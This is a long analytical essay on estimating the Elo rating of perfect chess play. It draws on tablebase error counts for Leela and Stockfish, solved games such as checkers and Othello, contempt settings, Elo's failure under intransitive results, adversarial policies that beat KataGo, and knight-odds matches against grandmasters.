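The bound is much lower if the weaker player plays better. By the same calculation, perfect play is at most 7,754 points above a "sensible" player who picks at random among three reasonable moves each turn. Carlsen is surely stronger than this player, so adding 7,754 to his peak rating of 2882 gives a bound of about 10,640 (10,602 in the circulating version).

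Neither number is a true upper bound, because the length of the game isn't fixed. Each extra turn adds 618 points to the first and 191 to the second. With 64 turns, they are 40,126 and 15,217, and a perfect player could presumably make a game last much longer.

The random mover's moves are independent by construction. Its rating of 477 is less certain, because it came from a pool in which many of the opponents were barely trying to win, and some chess players think a random mover belongs well below zero. The sensible player has no chance of holding a draw when the only move that does so looks absurd, because it never considers that move. Against an opponent who could always bring about such positions, it would lose every game, and there would be no bound.

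### What the estimates would mean for Stockfish

Ratings in the thousands are hard to judge by intuition, so we can use the formula at the start in reverse to convert them into draw rates. The table shows the share of games that Stockfish, rated 3650, would draw with a perfect player at each estimated rating. The last column gives the chance of a losing error per move that would produce that draw rate, assuming Stockfish faced the same risk on each of 64 moves and the perfect player punished every error.

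| Rating of perfect play | Basis | Games Stockfish would draw | Losing errors per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3700 | Draw rates, revised forum estimate | 86% | 0.2% |
| 3800 | Draw rates, original forum estimate | 59% | 0.8% |
| 4000 | Friedel's estimate | 24% | 2.2% |
| 4400 | Draw rates, line through CCRL engines | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| 5,237 | Draw rates, line through humans and engines | 1 in 4,600 | 12% |
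| 6,872 | Search depth, 80 plies | 1 in 57 million | 24% |
| 10,054 | Search depth, 128 plies | 1 in 5 quadrillion | 43% |

The bottom rows are hard to believe. If a perfect player were rated 6,872, Stockfish would on average make a losing error by its fourth move, but most experts think that nearly any reasonable opening holds the draw. Longer games would lower the error rate per move, but not enough to make the estimate plausible. A long chain of players, each beating the one below, could in theory produce a rating gap that large, because Elo's formula assumes that such gaps add up. But the total gap might not predict the result of a match between the players at the two ends.

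The upper rows are harder to rule out. At one minute a move, AlphaZero made about one losing error in every 6,400 moves against itself, or 0.016%. Friedel's figure of 4000 requires an error rate about 140 times as high. That is a large gap, but AlphaZero's rate leaves out errors that its opponent failed to exploit. A perfect opponent might also pose far harder problems, although it could choose quiet moves instead.

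The table treats all the ratings as if they came from one scale, but they don't. Stockfish 17.1, for example, is rated almost 3800 on CCRL's list for blitz (very fast games) and about 3600 on its list for slower games. Kominek (2026) explains in *Real engine ELO* that the two lists are unconnected pools and that fast games separate engines more widely. An estimate of 3700 for perfect play is therefore below Stockfish's blitz rating but above its rating for slower games.

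The link to human ratings is even weaker. The Stockfish project's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes rating the engine on a human scale as "virtually impossible", because people no longer draw or win enough games against it to measure its rating.

A perfect player's rating also depends on the opponents in the pool. A TalkChess member quoted by Laight (2026), also in *Real engine ELO*, sometimes plays the newest engines against Crafty, a much older and weaker engine, in slow games from the normal starting position. He says that Crafty always gets a draw within about ten games. This wasn't a controlled experiment, but one draw in ten would limit the rating gap to 512 points. The member suspects that Crafty gets these draws because modern engines lack practice against weak opponents. Laight suggests instead that long thinking time lets even a weak engine avoid its worst mistakes. If Laight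 is right, a perfect player's rating would fall as everyone else's thinking time grew.

Averaging the estimates wouldn't help, because they don't differ by random error around a common value. The straight line and the log-odds curve agree at the two ratings used to fit them, and constant and slowly shrinking gains per ply are hard to tell apart over the depths that Ferreira tested. The alternatives in each pair diverge only where there are no games to test them. The range from 3700 to 10,054 therefore shows how little we can infer about the rating of perfect play from the results of present players. It supports neither the claim that engines have almost reached the maximum nor the claim that thousands of points remain.

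We still need q, the share of games a strong engine would lose to an opponent who never errs. Nobody can play that match, but testers can count an engine's decisive errors exactly in positions with known theoretical values.

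## How many mistakes do engines make where the right answer is known?

In chess, almost all positions with known theoretical values are endings with few pieces, and tablebases store those values. Programmers build a tablebase by working backwards from every checkmate that its pieces allow.

A capture leads to an ending with one piece fewer, so the tables for smaller endings have to be built first. Promotions complicate this further, because a pawn can become any of four pieces. According to *Op1*, the chess site Lichess's announcement of its newest tables, the ending of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn requires tables for 175 eight-piece endings that can arise through promotion.

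Complete endgame tables exist for up to seven pieces. There are about 4.2 × 10^14 distinct seven-piece positions, or very roughly one in 10^30 of all legal chess positions. Eight pieces give about 90 times as many, and Lichess is not close to having a full set. The partial set it announced in February 2026 covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until something is captured, so the builders could ignore the endings with fewer than two pawns. The covered positions make up 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that people and engines reach.

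Some of the stored wins are useless in a real game. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) describes one in the new tables that takes 584 moves and is possible only if the fifty-move rule is ignored.

The new tables also reveal errors in past games. Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi, two of the best players of their time, drew a game in 1976 from an ending that White could have won. Michael Adams and Hannes Stefansson did the same in 2023, in a nine-piece ending that the builders could solve by extending their method. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found that even the world's best players make mistakes in small endings at a rate too high to ignore.

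### Leela Chess Zero in three- and four-piece endings

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that reproduces AlphaZero's method. In 2021, Haque, Wei and Müller at the University of Alberta compared its moves with tablebases in *On the Road to Perfection?*. They used nine endings and kept only the positions in which some legal moves preserve the theoretical value and others don't. That left about 20.7 million positions in which the engine could make a decisive error.

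Leela's neural network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result. The raw network plays the most probable move. With search, the program examines future positions one at a time and increasingly favours moves that lead to positions with good estimates. The researchers tested an intermediate version of the network, rated 1717 in games against other versions of itself, and a strong one rated 3062.

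The table adds up the mistakes in all nine endings, using the fuller counts in Haque's (2021) thesis, also called *On the Road to Perfection?*.

| Search steps per move | Mistakes, intermediate version | Error rate | Mistakes, strong version | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw network) | 2,062,448 | 10% | 47,586 | 0.23% |
| 400 | 171,949 | 0.83% | 714 | 1 in 29,000 |
| 800 | 115,659 | 0.56% | 249 | 1 in 83,000 |
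| 1,600 | 79,991 | 0.39% | 89 | 1 in 232,000 |

Training and search reinforced each other. Raising the search from 400 steps to 1,600 removed about half of the intermediate version's mistakes and seven-eighths of the strong version's. With 400 steps, the strong version made no mistakes in three-piece positions, and more than half of its 714 mistakes came in one ending, king and pawn against king and pawn.

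Most of the raw network's mistakes disappeared as soon as it could look ahead. In one queen ending, the network gave a move that only draws a probability of 10.7%, against 9.7% for the winning move. But it estimated a far better result after the winning move, so the search switched to that move within a few steps.

Search fails when the estimates are wrong. In a position with a white pawn against a black rook, two king moves win and a third only draws. The network gave the drawing move both the highest probability and the best estimate, and the search took about 12,000 steps to move off it. Search can also spoil a correct first choice. In an ending with one pawn each, the raw network chose the winning pawn move, but the search replaced it with a drawing king move and returned to the pawn move only after 2,700 steps.

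The researchers also sorted positions by how many plies separate the correct decision from checkmate. The raw network was least accurate at the distances with the fewest positions, even when those distances were short. A likely reason is that such positions were rare in its training, though the researchers left that question for later work.

### Stockfish, and exact endings in Go

The same group later compared Leela with Stockfish in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023). They used 17 endings with three to five pieces, with a 1% sample of the five-piece positions. Without search, Stockfish 15.1 made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones. Leela's rates were 1.32% and 1.07%.

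Those rates are weak evidence of how well either engine plays at full strength, because the researchers set both to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's strength setting then allowed. In king and queen against king and queen, Leela's raw error rate was about 1%, more than six times its rate in the earlier study, which used a different version of Leela and a different selection of positions.

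When the researchers let the engines search up to 400 positions in four of the endings, both improved greatly and Leela stayed ahead. But the two engines search very differently. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) reports that Stockfish had to examine about 4.1 million positions a move to match Leela at 400, so this limit left Stockfish with almost none of its usual strength.

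Stockfish still made some odd mistakes. With a queen and rook against a lone pawn, its raw choice threw away the win in 0.26% of won positions. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of these failures, compared with 57.5% of the positions Stockfish handled correctly. Human players rarely miss the chance to take the opponent's last pawn.

Search had much less effect in Go. Pieces stay on the board in Go, so nobody can build tablebases for its endings, but some endings split into independent regions that a program can solve separately and then combine. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on 120 such positions in which White wins by half a point. An exact solver playing White won all 120 against KataGo. When KataGo played White against the solver, searching 100 positions a move, it lost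 11.

Searching more positions, even more than 100,000, improved results on the test problems only slightly and inconsistently. In one position, KataGo failed to find the only winning move even after searching 200,000 positions, and it estimated its chance of winning at about a third when the true figure was 100%. A superhuman program can therefore make errors that extra computing power does little to correct.

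### Why these rates don't carry over to the middlegame

With 400 search steps, the strong Leela made one mistake in about 29,000 critical decisions. At that rate, if it had faced a critical decision on each of 64 moves, it would have made a decisive error in one game in 450. Tests of whole games suggest that this estimate is far too optimistic for engines in general.

In the TalkChess thread *Tablebase suggestion*, a member called Jouni reports a 50,000-game match between Stockfish and a copy of itself that could consult every tablebase for up to six pieces. Each side had ten seconds for the game, plus a tenth of a second per move. The version without tablebases won 13,671 games, lost 13,853 and drew 22,476, which puts it about one rating point behind, with a margin of error of one and a half points.

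Exact knowledge of positions with six or fewer pieces added almost nothing to the engine's score. The copy without tables finished 91 points short of an even score, which is equivalent to 182 half-point errors, or one in every 275 games. Looking up positions in the tables takes time, which may have offset a little of their benefit.

Yet the games contained many errors. They started from openings that favour White, and testers normally play each opening twice with colours reversed. Two error-free players would score one point each in every pair, whatever the opening's theoretical value. In this test only 57.4% of the pairs finished level. At least one game in each of the other 10,650 or so pairs must contain a decisive error, which amounts to at least 21% of all games. Since one side could hardly go wrong with six pieces or fewer, and gained so little from it, nearly all of these errors must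 have come earlier in the game.

Ten seconds is very little time, and unbalanced openings leave little margin for error, so slow games from the normal starting position would contain fewer decisive errors. Still, an engine that is almost flawless in endgames with few pieces can go wrong in a fifth of its games.

A search from a four-piece ending often reaches checkmate or a clear draw, which corrects the network's estimates. The middlegame has far more legal moves, and the search usually can't reach the end of the game, so the engine has to rely on uncorrected estimates. The Alberta counts already rise from three pieces to four. They also weight every position in a table equally, including bizarre ones that no game would produce, so even for endings they aren't error rates in actual play.

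### Positions that engines misjudge

Engines have also misjudged positions that people judge correctly. The best-known kind is the blockade, in which one side has far more material but cannot break through. In 2017 the Penrose Institute, founded by the physicist Roger Penrose, publicised a constructed example. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against four white pawns. The queen and rooks are shut in behind locked pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White can draw by moving only the king and keeping it on light squares. A competent player sees this quickly, but chess programs of the time rated Black as winning easily.

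An engine can misjudge a position without changing the result. For example, an engine playing White could rate its position as hopeless and still draw by moving its king back and forth because nothing looks better. The misjudgement loses points only earlier in the game, if an engine with a winning advantage lets the position become blocked, or if an engine in trouble passes up a blockade that would have drawn.

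Engines fail in a different way on positions that require deep calculation. *Chess AI* (2021) tested engines on Plaskett's Puzzle, a composed ending with a forced mate, and Stockfish 14 misjudged it until it had searched very deeply. More computing power eventually solves such positions, but it helps much less with a blockade, because a longer search finds only more shuffling and the engine needs some way to recognise that no progress is possible.

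Composers choose these positions because they are difficult, often after checking that engines fail on them. The positions therefore prove that engines have blind spots, but we can't use them to estimate how often those blind spots matter in ordinary games. A person who understands a blockade at once would also have to steer a much stronger opponent into it to benefit from it.

We can find some misjudgements without knowing the right answer. If we swap the colours and flip the board, the player to move has the same prospects as before, so an engine that gives the two versions very different evaluations must be wrong about at least one. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* found contradictions of this general kind in both Leela and Stockfish. Like the misjudged blockades, these are errors of evaluation, and many may never change the engine's move.

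### Checkers before and after the proof

In checkers, or draughts on an 8 × 8 board, play was already near perfect before anyone had proved the result of perfect play. *Checkers is solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) reported that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and dozens of computers had worked on the proof almost continuously since 1989. The team computed tables for every position with ten or fewer pieces, as slides from the University of Alberta describe, and connected them to the starting position by searching forwards.

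The strongest human player was Marion Tinsley, an American who lost fewer than ten games in four decades. Schaeffer (1996) records in *Marion Tinsley* that Tinsley won outright every tournament he entered after 1950 except his last, when he tied for first with Don Lafferty and Chinook, the program Schaeffer's group had written.

Tinsley played Chinook for the world championship in 1992. He won four games, lost two and drew 33, according to the University of Alberta's account. Championship games began from openings chosen by lot. If none of these openings was already lost, Chinook made at least one losing mistake in each of the four games it lost, and Tinsley made at least one in each of his two losses.

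The draw rate in that match was 85%, slightly below the 88% that AlphaZero reached against itself in chess at one second a move. The checkers players were close enough to perfect that one went years without losing, but they still made decisive errors in at least 15% of their games.

Even Tinsley's record gives only a minimum number of errors, because it doesn't show mistakes that no opponent could punish. Checkers experts did share misjudgements. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* shows a position that masters regarded as a certain win for White for 97 years, until Chinook refuted that judgement in less than a second.

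The proof established that the full program cannot lose. An opponent can at best draw, and only by making no decisive error.

### The claimed solution of Othello

Othello may be another theoretical draw. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) claims a weak solution of the standard 8 × 8 game, which has about 10^28 positions. Each move fills one square, so Takizawa divided the problem by the number of empty squares. He listed the 2,958,551 distinct positions with 50 empty squares in which the player to move has a legal move. He then chose 2,587 of them whose predicted values, if correct, would together prove a draw. To confirm the predictions, he used a modified version of the program Edax to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares.

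The result matches what expert players expected. *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, a March 2024 article in the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, cautioned that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed or replicated. Takizawa accepts that hardware faults are possible but thinks they are very unlikely to change the conclusion. He has published his code and data so others can repeat the work.

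Even a correct weak solution would be of little use for counting mistakes. Takizawa's program never loses from the starting position, but he doesn't guarantee that it will win after an opponent's blunder. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) defines a stronger standard, under which the solution covers every position that can arise when at least one player has made only optimal moves. Such a solution could be used to find the first decisive error in any game and check whether the opponent took advantage of it. The paper meets this standard for Othello on a 6 × 6 board.

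### What a skill ceiling looks like in data

Hex gives the clearest picture of a skill ceiling. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained AlphaZero-style programs on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Another program, MoHex, can play perfectly on these boards, so Jones could rate every program by its distance from perfect play.

On each board, the best programs started near random play and gained about 500 rating points for every tenfold increase in training computation until they reached perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven.

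Hex has no draws, so draws can't explain the flat part of the curves. Two perfect players who take turns to start will each win the games they start, so they end up with equal ratings. The gains stayed fairly steady until the programs were close to perfect, so the ceiling was hard to predict from the slope. Jones could recognise the ceiling because the curves flattened at the rating of a player already known to be perfect.

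Chess shows this pattern only in its smallest endings, where Leela's mistakes, checked against tablebases, fell towards zero as training and search increased. In the full game, engines gain less and less from each extra ply of search, but without a perfect opponent to compare them with, we can't tell whether that is because they are running out of errors to remove. When testers start from less forgiving openings and allow only seconds of thought, at least a fifth of the games contain decisive errors, so engines playing at that speed are still clearly short of perfect play.

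## Is a player who never errs the strongest opponent?

Many different players could be perfect in the sense of never making a decisive error, and their ratings could differ. In a drawn position, most of the legal moves may keep the draw, and nearly all of White's twenty possible first moves probably do. The choice among these moves does not affect the result against another error-free player, but it can greatly affect results against players who do make such errors.

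### Three players who never err

Suppose that chess is a theoretical draw, and consider three error-free players:

- The indifferent player picks at random among the moves that keep the theoretical value.
- The fast finisher does the same in drawn positions, but takes the shortest route to checkmate when it is winning and the longest when it is losing.
- The engine-guided player crosses out every decisive error and lets a strong engine, such as Stockfish, choose among the remaining moves.

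From the normal starting position, the fast finisher and the indifferent player have the same expected score against any given opponent. They choose moves in the same way until the opponent makes a decisive error, and then both are certain to win. The fifty-move rule stops the indifferent player from putting off the win forever. Neither ever reaches a lost position, so the fast finisher has an advantage only if the game starts from one, where holding out longer gives the opponent more chances to go wrong.

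The indifferent player, which treats all drawing moves as equal, would open with a rook's pawn as readily as with a centre pawn. It would give pawns away as long as the draw survived. It would tend to drift into worse positions until only a few moves held the draw, but it would always find one of them. Its opponent would mostly have positions in which nearly any sensible move was safe, so a strong engine would probably draw almost every game against it.

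The engine-guided player would keep the small advantages that the indifferent player gives up, so its opponents would face more critical decisions and lose more often. The ceiling on ratings depends on q, the share of games that a strong engine would lose to a perfect player. q could be close to zero if the perfect player is the indifferent one and much larger if it is the engine-guided one.

### The opponent-aware player

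An opponent-aware player chooses the move with the best expected score against the opponent it actually faces. Suppose that a position is drawn and that the opponent picks its reply at random from ten legal moves. After move X, nine replies hold the draw and one loses. After move Y, one reply holds the draw and nine lose. If nobody errs after that, the expected scores are

X: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55

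Y: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95

Both moves are theoretically drawn, so an error-free player may play either. One that chose between them at random would score 0.75 on average.

A further move, Z, allows fifty replies. One wins for the opponent, and the other 49 lose. An opponent who replies at random finds the winning reply 2% of the time, so Z scores 0.98. Z is the best move against this opponent, but an error-free player can never choose it because it is a decisive error.

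The case for Z no longer holds once the opponent has a little skill. Suppose the opponent finds the right reply with probability s, and otherwise picks at random as before.

| Chance of working out the right reply (s) | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

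Y overtakes Z when s reaches about 6%, and Y remains better than X against every imperfect opponent. A player who knows its opponents can therefore gain a lot without ever making a decisive error, by choosing well among the moves that keep the draw. Playing unsound moves adds a little more, and only against reliably weak opponents.

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on the chess site Lichess, explains the risk with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses each option a third of the time can't be outguessed, but also gains nothing from an opponent who always plays rock. Switching to paper wins every game until the opponent notices and plays scissors. Move Z carries the same risk. The opponent-aware player gets the best possible score against the opponent it has in mind, but may do worse than the indifferent player if it is wrong about that opponent.

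### How contempt works

Nobody has an exact model of a chess opponent, but an engine can use a rough one. Contempt is a setting that makes an engine assume a weaker opponent and so avoid safe, drawish moves. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* describes Leela Chess Zero's version, which relies on its neural network's separate estimates of the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

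An expected score alone would not be enough, because a certain draw has the same expected score as an even chance of winning or losing. The project's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) describes a tournament game that Leela's estimates showed to be a "dead draw" from early on.

To use contempt, the user enters one side's rating and the rating gap between the players. Leela rescales the network's three estimates to fit players of those strengths, then searches for the moves that lead to the best rescaled results.

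A standard model of chess results shows why this favours sharp positions. In Ajedrecista's TalkChess thread *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*, a member named Oliver Roese writes it as

chance of a win = f(b − e)

chance of a loss = f(−b − e)

where f(x) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400)), and the remaining probability is the chance of a draw. Here b is one side's advantage, and e is larger in more drawish positions. We can work out b and e from the network's estimates, add the assumed difference in strength to b, and calculate the chances again. Leela's own formula differs in detail.

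The table does this for two positions with made-up estimates, adding an advantage of 200 points on the model's scale.

| Position | Win / draw / loss between equals | Expected score | Win / draw / loss with the advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 2% / 96% / 2% | 50% | 6% / 93% / 1% | 53% |
| Sharp | 25% / 44% / 31% | 47% | 51% / 36% / 12% | 69% |

The quiet position is slightly better between equals, but the sharp one is better by 16 percentage points against the weaker opponent. An engine with this setting would therefore choose a slightly worse position to get a sharp game.

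*Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* describes how the grandmaster Matthew Sadler set Leela's contempt with White rated 2700 and Black 2300. In the Semi-Slav, a well-known defence, Leela recommended that White push the g-pawn two squares on move five, which players almost never do. When Sadler gave such ideas to Stockfish or Komodo, those engines steered back towards a worse but holdable endgame. To see the point of an idea, he had to let Leela play it out with the same contempt setting.

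Sadler's settings were more extreme than he intended. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* explains that the version he used handled ratings below 2800 badly, and that his settings were roughly equivalent to 2300 against 1950 in the corrected version. It also warns that suggestions at extreme settings may not be sound at the highest level. The low rating affects only the estimated results, so the search still finds tactics far beyond a 2300-rated player.

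Contempt is a crude way to account for the opponent, because it uses only their rating. It assumes that weaker players go wrong more often in sharp positions, which Sadler notes isn't always true. With contempt on, Leela would play the same way against two opponents rated 2300 even if one defended brilliantly and the other played endgames badly. Users can also enter a negative rating gap, which makes Leela look for solid lines against a stronger opponent.

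Leela relies on the same kind of trade-off in its handicap games against people. The Lichess post shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, although this makes its position objectively worse. An opponent of Leela's strength would probably punish the retreat, but people often fail to.

### Why one rating can't describe these players

Elo uses a single number to predict a player's results against everyone. Suppose that Stockfish scores 99% against a group of grandmasters, while the indifferent player wins 20% of its games against them and draws the rest, for a score of 60%. The Elo formula would then put Stockfish 798 points above the grandmasters and the indifferent player only 70 points above them. Stockfish would be rated 728 points higher than the indifferent player, yet it could never win a game against it.

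No player in this example loses to a weaker one. The ratings fail because Elo assumes that gaps add up. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, then A must be 200 above C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) shows that Elo can therefore go wrong even when the players have a clear order of strength, and proposes giving each player two scores instead of one.

The failure is worse when strength goes round in a circle. Rock, paper and scissors would all get the same rating, so Elo would predict an even match between any two of them, although one always wins. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the exact condition for Elo to fit. Let p(A,B) be the chance that A beats B. For every three players,

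log [p(A,B)/p(B,A)] + log [p(B,C)/p(C,B)] + log [p(C,A)/p(A,C)] = 0

Each term is the rating gap implied by one pairing, up to a constant, so the condition means that the gaps around the cycle of three players sum to zero.

This rule has failed for real Go programs. Balduzzi and colleagues compared three: a version of AlphaGo that used a value network to judge positions, a version that used a policy network to suggest moves, and an older program called Zen.

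| Match | Share the first program won | Elo's prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Each program beat the next, and Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The last column comes from a system in which every player has a rating r and two further numbers, u and v. The prediction for player 1 against player 2 depends on

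r₁ − r₂ + u₁v₂ − v₁u₂

The extra terms change sign when the players swap places, so they can represent one player's advantage over a particular opponent. They also make the system harder to interpret, because it no longer ranks all the players in a single order.

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) shows that when results contain cycles, Elo ratings depend on who plays whom. The indifferent player's rating would also depend on its opponents. It would be rated far below Stockfish in a pool of grandmasters, but might be rated above Stockfish in a pool of top engines, where Stockfish sometimes loses and the indifferent player never does.

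### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

A player can also be very strong against its usual opponents and still make terrible errors against an unusual one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, which is far stronger than the best human professionals.

Wang and colleagues trained a new program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing itself. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's internal settings. The adversary is close to an opponent-aware player in the sense used here, except that it had to learn about its opponent by experiment.

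The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. Once KataGo had a simple rule against passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary led KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the whole group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. With 10 million positions a move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

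Human amateurs could beat this adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs. Because the adversary plays so badly by ordinary standards, KataGo almost certainly had winning positions in most of these games before losing them.

The strategy was simple enough for a person to learn. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the games and then, without help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of their games. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would expect to beat any opponent.

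KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. This worked against the original adversary, but in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) beat the improved program by training new adversaries. They also tried two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer.

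| Defence | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

In all three cases, the defending program searched 65,536 positions per move. The successful attacks were again variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but training the programs against one version didn't reliably help them against the next.

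Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones. That adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but did less well when KataGo searched more. More search usually helped KataGo. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's summary, reports that one ring attack won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move and 27% when it searched 65,536.

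Changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play causes it. A program that only plays itself never meets an opponent who aims for positions that both copies misjudge. This is an extreme form of the shared-misjudgement explanation for draws. KataGo's results against itself didn't reveal that an amateur-level opponent could beat it almost every time.

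### Do the gains disappear near perfect play?

Some would reply that opponent-awareness matters only against weak players, since the extra points it earns should shrink to nothing as opponents approach errorless play. The gain must vanish in the limit, because nobody can score more than half a point from a drawn position against an opponent who never errs. In the example with moves X and Y, the advantage of choosing Y falls from 0.40 to 0.04 as the opponent's chance of working out the right reply rises from zero to 90%.

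Over a whole game, however, the gain can stay large even when the opponent rarely errs. An engine that makes few losing errors against its equals may make many more when a stronger opponent presses, as in the earlier example. An opponent-aware player could apply that pressure by avoiding exchanges and prolonging the game, which creates more critical decisions. It could also steer toward the kinds of decisions the engine tends to get wrong, which would raise the engine's error rate per decision.

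There is some evidence that strength becomes more consistent at high levels of skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) proposed that rock-paper-scissors cycles are most common at middling levels and become rarer towards both extremes, which gives the game the shape of a spinning top. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, found this pattern in more than a billion games between people. Cycles were most common at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, where most players are, and became less common at higher ratings. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern for human players of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

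But these studies cover only existing players. People had used KataGo for about three years before Wang and colleagues trained their adversary, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness. A survey of Go players then would have found no amateur-level player who regularly beat superhuman programs. The cycle appeared only when somebody looked for it, so a lack of cycles among existing players is weak evidence that no such opponent is possible.

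What Leela's developers did is consistent with the reply but doesn't settle the matter either. According to Leela Chess Zero's record of its tournament settings, they set contempt to zero for three successive finals against Stockfish in the Top Chess Engine Championship. Contempt based on a rating gap doesn't help between near-equals, but a detailed model of the positions that Stockfish misjudges might still have won extra points.

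The Go results may not carry over to chess. Wang and colleagues tested only Go, and they accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A direct test would train an adversary against a fixed version of Stockfish from the normal starting position. If the adversary won almost no games even after long training, that would support the view that little is left to gain from knowing the opponent. Frequent wins would show that Stockfish makes many errors that don't show up in its draws against its usual rivals.

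## What do handicap games show that even games hide?

In a handicap game, the stronger player starts at a disadvantage. In chess, the stronger player usually gives up a piece. A player who gives knight odds, for example, starts without a knight. The handicap can also be less time to think or a bad opening.

Handicaps are useful when even games no longer separate the players. Stockfish would beat Carlsen in nearly every even game, which would show that the gap is large but not how large. If Stockfish started without one of its pieces, it might score 50%, which would make the gap measurable. Two engines that draw nearly every game from the normal starting position may get different results from a bad position if only one of them can hold it.

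### What a draw from a lost position means

Each decisive error gives away half a point, or a whole point if it turns a win into a loss. The result of a game therefore depends only on the value of the starting position and the errors that follow:

stronger side's score = value of the start + points the opponent gives away − points the stronger side gives away

At knight odds, the stronger player starts without a knight. Nobody has proved that this position is lost against perfect play, but strong players hardly doubt it. If they are right, a draw means that the opponent's mistakes gave away at least half a point, and a win for the stronger player means that they gave away at least a full point.

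The side giving odds starts in a theoretically lost position. Every move loses against perfect play, so all its moves are theoretically equal, and giving odds well means choosing among them with the opponent in mind.

### Knight odds

Komodo Dragon, a commercial engine, held the best knight-odds record against grandmasters until late 2024. It won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches, according to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024). That is 7 points from 21 games, the score that Elo's formula predicts for a player rated 120 points below the opponents.

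Leela's developers first gave knight odds with an ordinary network and the contempt setting. In March 2024 this version lost 7–3 to David Navara, a grandmaster rated 2688. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, says Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 games by hand. Navara settled on five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens, keep the position simple, avoid weaknesses and watch the clock. After winning the first two games easily, he shortened the time limit to give Leela better chances.

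Ordinary networks play poorly with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that the network's play got worse as the developers removed more material, especially bishops. The network seemed to evaluate positions as if the missing bishops were still there, and it neglected the weak pawns they would have protected. This is probably because its training games all began with a full set of pieces.

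The developers then trained Leela networks further on knight-odds games between the contempt version of Leela and an engine that imitated strong human play. A network trained on such games should learn to estimate the chances of winning against a humanlike opponent rather than another copy of Leela. The bot no longer needed contempt because these estimates already reflect how hard a position is for such an opponent.

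In an unofficial match in 2024, the new network won 14 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, drew 2 and lost 2. Each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. The network's score of 15 out of 18 implies a rating 280 points above Lenderman's. Relative to its opponent, it performed 400 points better than Komodo Dragon did relative to its own opponents.

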